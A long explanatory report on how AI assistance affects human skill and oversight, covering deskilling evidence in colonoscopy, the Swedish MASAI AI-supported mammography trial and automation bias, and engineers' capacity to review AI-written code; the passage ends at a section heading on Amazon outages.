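Professional bodies have drawn different conclusions about detection software from much the same evidence. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European endoscopy society recommends the software, a guideline in the *British Medical Journal* recommends against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association takes no position. If using the software makes doctors worse when they work without it, that would be a reason against recommending it.

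### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors find less without AI after using it regularly. They studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres were part of a larger trial, ACCEPT, in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors who used AI regularly also performed many examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared those examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

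All 19 doctors were experienced. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In a statistical model that allowed for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.89. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change.)

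The fall varied by centre and by doctor. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them the women's patients. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at centres with high starting rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could also explain the fall among the five women.

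Doctors did not appear to find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the AI and 0.063 afterwards, and 6 cancers before and 8 afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but they suggest that any adenomas the doctors began to miss were mostly at an earlier stage.

### What else could explain the fall

In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting for a less urgent examination may have had fewer adenomas.

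The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The statistical model adjusts for age only coarsely, dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. For more than a third of the patients, the researchers did not know the reason for the examination.

The two periods also fell in different seasons. The first began in September and the second ended in March, and people who come for a colonoscopy in autumn may differ from those who come in winter. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal, not a demonstrated effect, because season, case mix or a trend over time might explain it.

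Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the paper does not make clear whether chance alone decided who was examined without AI in the second period. If staff knew in advance which days were AI days, they could have booked some patients accordingly. Zhou also regrets that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. Doctors who hurry this inspection find less, whether or not they have used AI.

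With AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before the software arrived. An earlier randomized trial had found that this software raises detection by about a fifth. A fifth more than 22.4% is 27%, which is close to the observed 25.3%, while a fifth more than 28.4% would be 34%. The software therefore seems to have raised detection by about the usual amount, but from a lower starting point. This pattern is consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, or with the doctors searching less carefully whether or not the AI was on. It fits less well with the doctors getting worse only when the AI was off.

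Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI lowers a doctor's unaided detection rate, a trial that compares AI and non-AI examinations by the same doctors will exaggerate the benefit of AI. In Poland, such a trial would have reported that AI raised detection from 22% to 25%, although the centres' rate was 28% before they introduced AI. Zhou replies that it is hard to know how many trials this affects without checking whether the doctors in each control group had been using AI.

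### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

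The experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the drop was not statistically significant. Between those two phases, the rate fell for three of the six doctors and rose for the other three.

The less experienced doctors gained from the software while they had it. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, and in the final phase it was 36.3%. The last figure looks like a lasting improvement, but it mostly reflects who was doing the examinations. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase, and the doctors with the highest rates performed a larger share than before. If all seven had kept exactly their original rates, the group's figure would still have risen to about 36%. A statistical model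 that allows for differences between the doctors, though not between their patients, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.34. (The same arithmetic does not explain away the Polish result. If each Polish centre had kept its original rate, the overall figure for the second period would have been about 29%.)

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. This is harder to judge for the less experienced group, because an average of 17 months separated their first-phase and final examinations. They might have improved anyway in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The AI could also have slowed their learning, which experiments on novices in other fields have tested more directly. Or they may have had little left to learn, since earlier research cited in the paper found that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies.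 The trial cannot separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of doctors who trained without AI.

### Can both results be right?

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma, confirmed in the laboratory | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
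| AI use during the "after" period | On some days | None |
| Detection before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Their intervals for the odds ratio overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both are compatible with a true odds ratio of 0.8. That would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 24%, a fall large enough to matter to patients. The Norwegian trial therefore shows that a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely under Norwegian conditions, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss among experienced doctors. The overlap doesn't show that the studies agree, however. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the Polish odds ratio at 0.74 times the Norwegian one, with an interval of 0.54 to 1.03, so chance could only just explain the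 whole difference.

The Polish and Norwegian results may also differ because the Norwegian measure ignores polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If AI leads doctors to overlook mainly tiny adenomas, the decline would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian trial. The stable number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, which would also make the Polish result less alarming for patients.

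Another possible explanation, which Pedersen and colleagues favour, is timing. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. On average, the experienced Norwegian doctors did their final examinations about four months after their examinations with AI. If reliance on the software wears off within weeks, they would have performed normally for most of the final phase. Many hospitals use AI only in some rooms or on some days while they introduce it, which would be closer to the Polish case.

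Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the AI, since it had not improved their detection. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked the software, and that a few found its sound especially disturbing. Doctors who ignore the software's boxes are unlikely to do worse without them. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), a randomized trial, also found no benefit for highly experienced doctors. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish trial in which experts' detection rose from 47.3% to 59.9% with AI, while non-experts did not gain significantly. The Norwegian result may therefore not apply to experts who rely on the software.

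The two studies do not come from rival camps. Yuichi Mori, an endoscopist at the University of Oslo, is an author of both.

### Evidence from Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023 and found no loss either. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched so that the patients were similar. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed continued to improve in examinations without it, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

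This resembles the Polish arrangement of mixed use, so it is the more direct challenge to the Polish finding. It does have weaknesses. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and an improvement of that kind could mask a loss. The study also left out novices. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomed the results, notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. (The editorial also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 were experienced.)

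Nobody appears to have repeated the Polish study elsewhere with a stronger design. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (September 2026) calls the evidence inconsistent, citing one observational study that suggests doctors find less after AI has helped them and one prospective trial that found no such loss.

### Lost skill or changed attention

If the fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate was real, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it, because they did not lack practice. They had worked without AI for almost three decades, and in the second period they still performed 648 of their 1,382 diagnostic examinations without it. Three months of part-time help seems unlikely to have eroded such a well-established skill. A change in their habits of attention seems more plausible.

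A 2022 experiment by Troya and colleagues offers some support. People watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when detection software was on, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, infer that doctors using AI wait for its cues instead of searching the screen systematically. This would be automation bias, or at least the inattention that often accompanies it. But Troya and colleagues found the narrower gaze while the software was running. It could explain the Polish result only if it persisted on days when the software was off, which remains untested. El‐Sayed and colleagues are unsure whether gaze or a more general loss of focus is responsible.

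A more recent trial suggests that gaze does affect detection. According to GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial*, a blog post from September 2026, doctors found more adenomas, without taking longer over the examination, when they got live feedback on how much they looked towards the edges of the screen. If this result holds up, software could train doctors to search more widely, as well as marking polyps for them.

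van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which polyps matter. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is reasonable as a principle, but the Polish figures give little sign that patients got anything in return, since detection with AI was no higher than it had been before.

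The remedy depends on whether doctors' attention has drifted or they have lost skill, since attention should recover sooner. The Norwegian and Japanese results fit a temporary lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill, but they also fit no effect at all.

### A study that could settle it

Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Their paper proposes randomized crossover trials, in which some doctors would start with AI and others without it, and the groups would later swap. Both groups would work through the same months, which would remove the problems of season and changing patients.

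A trial of deskilling should randomize the doctors. ACCEPT assigns patients to AI or non-AI days, which is a good way to measure what the software does for patients. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) expresses hope that the trial will eventually show an effect on cancer and deaths. But when every doctor at a centre uses the software on some days, there is no comparison group to show how they would have performed if they had never used it. A crossover trial also assumes that any effect of AI on the doctors fades before they swap groups, so a safer design would keep some doctors without AI throughout.

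All the doctors would need regular periods of work without AI, with patients assigned at random. The researchers should confirm adenomas in the laboratory, record withdrawal time and count serrated polyps separately. These flat growths can also turn into cancer, but the Polish study left them out of its detection rate. Budzyń and his colleagues agree that a loss might be greater for serrated polyps because they are harder to see. Testing again a few weeks and a few months after the AI is removed would show whether any loss lasts. Examining some patients, or their videos, a second time would give an actual catch rate.

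Such a trial would need about 1,900 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 24%, and more because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other. It would also need many more than six experienced doctors. Withholding AI from some patients raises an ethical question, though a modest one while professional bodies disagree about whether to recommend it.

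### The European curriculum

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has already published recommendations on how doctors should learn to use AI, without waiting for that trial (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). A panel of specialists voted on them in February 2025, six months before the Polish study appeared in print. There were too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally, so the recommendations are expert opinion, but each won at least 90% agreement.

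Doctors should have basic competence in ordinary endoscopy before they use AI. They should learn how the systems work and where they fail, and practise with approved products. They should also know about automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which a person who has seen the software make mistakes starts to ignore it even when it is right. They should not rely on AI alone for clinical decisions. Mori and colleagues admit that there is no established way to eliminate these biases, so awareness may not achieve much.

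The most practical recommendation is to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced. The curriculum says that a hospital may also need a washout period without the software to see how its doctors perform alone, and could consider withdrawing the AI if the results are bad. This would at least expose any hidden safety debt. A hospital that always leaves the software on doesn't know how well its doctors currently detect adenomas unaided, yet it may still rely on them to find what the AI misses.

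But monitoring individual doctors is difficult. For a doctor who performs 200 unaided colonoscopies a year and finds adenomas in 28% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, as large as the fall in the Polish study. Hospitals would have to pool results across doctors or wait several years. The curriculum sets no threshold for action.

Van de Sande and colleagues would go further and schedule regular work or simulation with the AI off, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. If the software works as well as it did in the trials, then in about eight of every 100 patients examined without it, the doctor would find no adenoma but would have found at least one with AI. Simulation avoids this, but doctors who know they are being tested may search harder than usual.

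Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of competence. The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning to search without it, because the evidence is too limited.

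## Breast screening: AI in place of a second reader

Colonoscopy software adds a second check to an examination that one doctor performs. Breast screening in Europe usually has two readers already, and AI can take over most of the second reader's work. Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms (breast X-rays). European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to call the woman back for more tests.

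The second reading is a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an analysis of earlier studies, which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Radiologists therefore do 10,000 extra readings to find about four more cancers.

### How the AI sorts mammograms

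In 2023, Lång and colleagues published the first results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that they believe was the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group a woman was in, but the radiologists did. Sixteen radiologists at one unit did all the reading, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

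In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had to look at the mammogram without the marks first, although they could see the score from the start. They decided whom to call back, but had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to produce a score for 0.8% of women, whose mammograms went through ordinary double reading.

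Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women to check that the trial was safe to continue. For every 10,000 women, ordinary double reading took about 20,800 readings, including those at consensus meetings. The radiologists called back 204 of them, of whom 51 had cancer and 153 did not.

With AI, about 9,200 of 10,000 women had scores of 1 to 9. Single readers found 9 cancers among them, only one or two of which were in the 7,600 women with scores of 1 to 7. Another 720 women had a score of 10, and pairs of radiologists found 52 cancers among them. In total, the radiologists did about 11,600 readings and called back 215 women, of whom 61 had cancer and 154 did not. They found more cancers than without AI, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found was on the edge of statistical significance at this point in the trial. The position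 paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a larger increase over the whole trial, from 5.0 per 1,000 women without AI to 6.4 with it.

| Per 10,000 women | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings (first 80,000 women) | 20,800 | 11,600 |
| False alarms (first 80,000 women) | 153 | 154 |
| Cancers found at screening (whole trial) | 50 | 64 |
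| Interval cancers (whole trial) | 18 | 16 |

### Why interval cancers matter

The number of cancers found at screening is an incomplete measure of success. It rises when radiologists find growths that would never have harmed anyone, and it leaves out the cancers they missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years, if no further screening is due). They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Some are invisible on the earlier mammogram, so not all are mistakes, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% had already looked highly suspicious. If a single reader with AI missed cancers that a second reader would have caught, many of them should later be diagnosed as interval cancers.

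The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which is equivalent to between about six fewer and about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women with AI. The trial therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

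It did show that the AI-supported version was "non-inferior", meaning no worse than double reading by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers had set that margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the saving in work into account. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, is just inside it. How reassuring this is depends on whether three more interval cancers per 10,000 women would be acceptable in exchange for nearly halving the readings. That is a value judgement, although the most likely result is no increase in interval cancers.

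Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Per 10,000 women, the AI group had 14 more cancers found at screening but only 2 fewer interval cancers. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones were probably like cancers that stayed undetected in the other group throughout the follow-up. Some of these would have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding them raises sensitivity but leads to unnecessary treatment.

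Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. The results for the whole trial are more reassuring. According to the European position paper, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. Later rounds of screening should help show whether the AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier. If it does, the women in the AI group should have fewer of them next time.

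### What happens when the AI is wrong

MASAI measured the whole workflow and did not test whether radiologists would catch planted errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had tested this on a small scale. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which presumably built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

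When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25%, and even very experienced ones only 46%. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without a suggestion.

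*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap by testing a real commercial AI. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found 71% of these (about 10) unaided and 39% (5 or 6) with the AI. This result is more serious than Dratsch's because these readers had shown that they could see the cancers.

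The test was small, and its set of mammograms was unusual because the AI was wrong on almost half of them. Everyone also read without AI first. The readers did better with AI on 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them instead of 21%, so they did not simply obey the software. They may have become generally less inclined to call women back, perhaps because they expected the AI to flag anything important. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on the missed cancers 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47, which seems too small a change to explain the loss alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers called it a pilot study and wanted its results to inform larger ones.

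Other studies have found that AI directs radiologists' attention usefully. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes one with 12 radiologists and 150 women, in which the radiologists were more accurate overall with AI and spent longer looking at the areas that contained real lesions. Both sets of findings can be true, because a good AI helps radiologists detect the many cancers it marks but makes them worse at detecting the few it misses. The net effect depends on how many it misses, and in MASAI it was favourable or neutral.

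MASAI's designers expected the scores to influence radiologists and tried to make use of this. A high score should make a reader search harder, while a low score should discourage false alarms. Lång and colleagues took the stable rate of false alarms as a sign that automation bias had done no harm, but that rate only tests whether readers called back too many women. A reader who trusts a low score too much would miss cancers. The evidence on missed cancers is the later result for interval cancers, which is reassuring but imprecise.

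The workflow is also open to a common-cause failure, in which one AI error weakens three safeguards at once. If the AI gives a cancer a score of 5, the mammogram gets no second reader and no marks, and the one radiologist who reads it has been told that the risk is low. Earlier studies of the same software found that about 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. If that was also true in MASAI, single readers missed 8 or 9 cancers per 10,000 women in the lower-scoring group, about as many as they found. Some of the missed cancers would have been invisible to anyone.

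A programme can avoid part of this problem by hiding the AI's result from the radiologist. In a 2023 Stockholm study, an AI replaced one of two independent readers. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the remaining radiologist and the AI did as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms. In the same study, the AI was also tested as a third reader alongside two radiologists who did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading. Using the AI this way keeps both radiologists practising unaided, but does not reduce their work.

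### Practice for experienced and new readers

MASAI offers some evidence about experienced radiologists' unaided skill, because the same people read for both groups. If working with AI had made them worse without it, as may have happened in colonoscopy, they should have found fewer cancers in the double-reading group. But they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women in that group, similar to the rate of about 5 per 1,000 in the programme before the trial. However, the trial lasted only 20 months, and randomisation meant the radiologists still read without AI in about half their sessions. They would get no such practice in a programme that used AI for every woman for ten years.

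With AI in place of a second reader, radiologists would see as many cancers as before, in little more than half the readings, but would rarely find one with no help from the software. In the first 80,000 women, readers saw about 450 cancers in the AI group and 406 in the other group, counting each cancer once for every radiologist assigned to read it. Only 6 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group were on mammograms where the software provided no marks. The rule that radiologists look first without the marks preserves some of this practice, provided they take the first look seriously when they know that help is coming. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends going further and forming an opinion before opening any of the AI's output.

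Attention may be a bigger problem than skill. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour would see a cancer about every four hours in ordinary screening, every 20 hours in MASAI's single-reading list, and every 100 hours among mammograms with scores of 1 to 7. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. MASAI's readers regularly returned to lists with a normal share of cancers, which may have kept them alert. A programme could test whether readers stay alert without such breaks by slipping mammograms with known cancers into the low-risk list.

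New radiologists could instead fail to learn to read mammograms well. Lång and colleagues allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read alone, which excluded one of the 16. If a programme kept this rule, newcomers would spend two years on the high-risk list, where one woman in 14 had cancer, compared with one in 200 in ordinary screening. They would see plenty of cancers, already marked, but far fewer of the normal mammograms from which readers learn what to ignore. They would then move to a list where only one woman in 1,000 has a cancer that the reader finds. MASAI could not detect such a failure to acquire skill, because nearly all its readers had learned the job before the AI arrived.

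The limited evidence about trainees suggests that they need protection. In the simulation in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, when trainee radiologists had categorized a case correctly but received a wrong risk estimate, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, which also studied trainees, found that when AI changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted it more than their own judgement. But when it changed their rating, it had often drawn attention to something they had overlooked. Programmes could train people on unsorted sets of old mammograms with known outcomes, which would restore the normal mix of cases without putting patients at risk.

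### New software and new equipment

MASAI tested one version of one AI system with one make of mammography machine, but hospitals replace both over time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

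This is an improvement in the software, but its effect on the workflow is less certain. The share of screen-detected cancers outside the top score fell by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%, so single readers would see cancers about half as often and might become less attentive. The cancers that are hardest to see would be as likely as before to be among the exams they read. Lång and colleagues plan to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the software on them. This would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists respond to the change.

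A fault could also go unnoticed for a long time. Pesapane warns that a tool can get worse after installation without radiologists seeing anything they would recognize as a malfunction. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear and are rare. Each half of MASAI included 53,000 women but had only 80 or 90 interval cancers, so a rise of 20% would be hard to tell from chance. Lång and colleagues therefore want programmes to monitor the algorithm's performance directly.

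### Could a programme go back to double reading?

If the AI became unavailable or lost its users' trust, the fallback would be double reading, which takes about 80% more readings. MASAI still had enough radiologists to double-read the few mammograms that the software failed to score. A programme that had reduced its staff to match the lower workload would not have enough readers to return to double reading. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year. If it adopted the Swedish arrangement, it would save around 1.9 million readings annually, and restoring them would require nearly 400 people reading 5,000 mammograms each. New readers take years to train. If the programme still named double reading as its fallback, the cost of keeping or rebuilding that capacity would be a safety debt.

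Double reading was already under strain before AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that shortages of experienced radiologists make it difficult to sustain in several countries. Germany requires two independent readers, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* says the workload is expected to grow as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. For some programmes, the realistic alternative to AI may be one radiologist working alone, or longer waits. The evidence for AI over single reading is strong. Single reading detects about four fewer cancers per 10,000 women than double reading, whereas AI-supported readers in MASAI detected 14 more.

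This is a good argument for using AI where radiologists are scarce, but a weaker one for letting their number fall further. A programme could assign a random tenth of women to ordinary double reading, which would reduce the saving in readings only from 44% to about 40%. Its radiologists would keep some unaided practice, and the programme would have an up-to-date comparison between the two methods. However, the women in that tenth would miss any benefit the AI brings, which becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

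### Who is adopting it

Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, mainly because of staff shortages, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Randomized trials are under way in Norway and Australia. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's national health service said in October 2026 that it was "exploring" the technology because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, the staff who take the images. Radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) noted that MASAI applies less directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reader to replace, and that the trial covered only one round of screening.

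American experience is also a reason for caution. Pesapane recalls that US hospitals widely adopted an older generation of detection software, and insurers paid for it, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. MASAI's results are much better than the older software's, and they come from a randomized trial.

Britain is running its own trial, EDITH, before changing its programme. The trial started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites and nearly 700,000 women, according to 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. At least one radiologist will read every mammogram, and the health service will change its practice only if AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the present system. The trial will last three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer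 screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. EDITH will include more than six times as many women as MASAI, so it could measure AI's effect on interval cancers much more precisely if its researchers follow the women for long enough.

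## Software: engineers who approve AI-written code

AI nearly halved the amount of reading radiologists had to do in the Swedish breast screening trial, but in software it has given engineers more to read. At some companies AI now writes most of the code, and engineers still have to approve it even though AI writes it faster than they can read it.

### How a change reaches users

To change a program, such as a shop's checkout page, an engineer first edits a private copy of the code. Automated tests then run the new version on inputs whose correct outputs have already been written down. If it passes, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read line by line, question and approve. After approval, the engineer merges the change into the shared code, and the company deploys it to production, the live system that customers use. Careful companies release a change to a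 small share of users first, so that if something breaks, they can go back to the old version before most customers notice.

Review, the step in which a colleague approves the code, catches some errors that tests miss. It also means at least two people know how each part of the program works.

An AI coding agent can do everything up to the pull request, including editing files, running tests and trying again when they fail. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, studied how its staff used such an agent in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. By August 2025 the agent typically took up to 21 actions in a row without human input, compared with 10 six months earlier. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic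 merged, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

### Who has time to read it?

As an invented example, suppose ten engineers each submit two changes a day, and a colleague takes 30 minutes to review each change carefully. The team then spends ten hours a day on review, or one hour per engineer. Suppose also that one change in ten contains a serious bug, which a reviewer needs 15 minutes on average to find. By the formula in Lijo's model of checking, a 30-minute review catches 86% of these bugs, so reviewers miss about one every four working days.

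Now suppose AI lets the team submit eight times as many changes, with bugs just as common per change. Careful review would take 80 hours a day, the team's entire working time. If the engineers instead double their reviewing to two hours a day each, they have seven and a half minutes per change.

| | Changes per day | Review time per engineer | Minutes per change | Catch rate | Bugs past review per day |
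|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 1 hour | 30 | 86% | 0.3 |
| AI doubles output | 40 | 2 hours | 30 | 86% | 0.5 |
| Eight times the output, hurried review | 160 | 2 hours | 7.5 | 39% | 9.7 |
| Eight times the output, careful review | 160 | 8 hours | 30 | 86% | 2.2 |

With hurried review, about 36 times as many bugs get through as before. The larger number of changes accounts for a factor of eight, and the lower catch rate for the rest. Without more reviewing, the number would return to its earlier level only if the AI put a serious bug in one change in 360 instead of one in ten.

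Some real workloads are at least this heavy. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, who had shipped 22 AI-written pull requests one day and 27 another. At 30 minutes each, the 27 would take a colleague 13.5 hours to review. Cherny's output is exceptional. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) relays more typical figures from the software firm Faros AI, which found that teams with high AI adoption merge 98% more pull requests and that review time rises by 91%. If the 91% refers to a team's total review time, reviewers spend about as long on each change as before, as in the second row of the table. If it refers to the time per pull request, the total has nearly quadrupled.

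Reviewers may also do worse than the formula predicts, because it doesn't account for boredom. Amazon's top security engineer argues that human approval of AI actions breaks down under repetition, noting that "humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). The ten engineers, with two hours each, could spend half an hour on each of 40 changes and approve the other 120 without careful review, but they would have to know in advance which 40 were dangerous.

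### Amazon's outages

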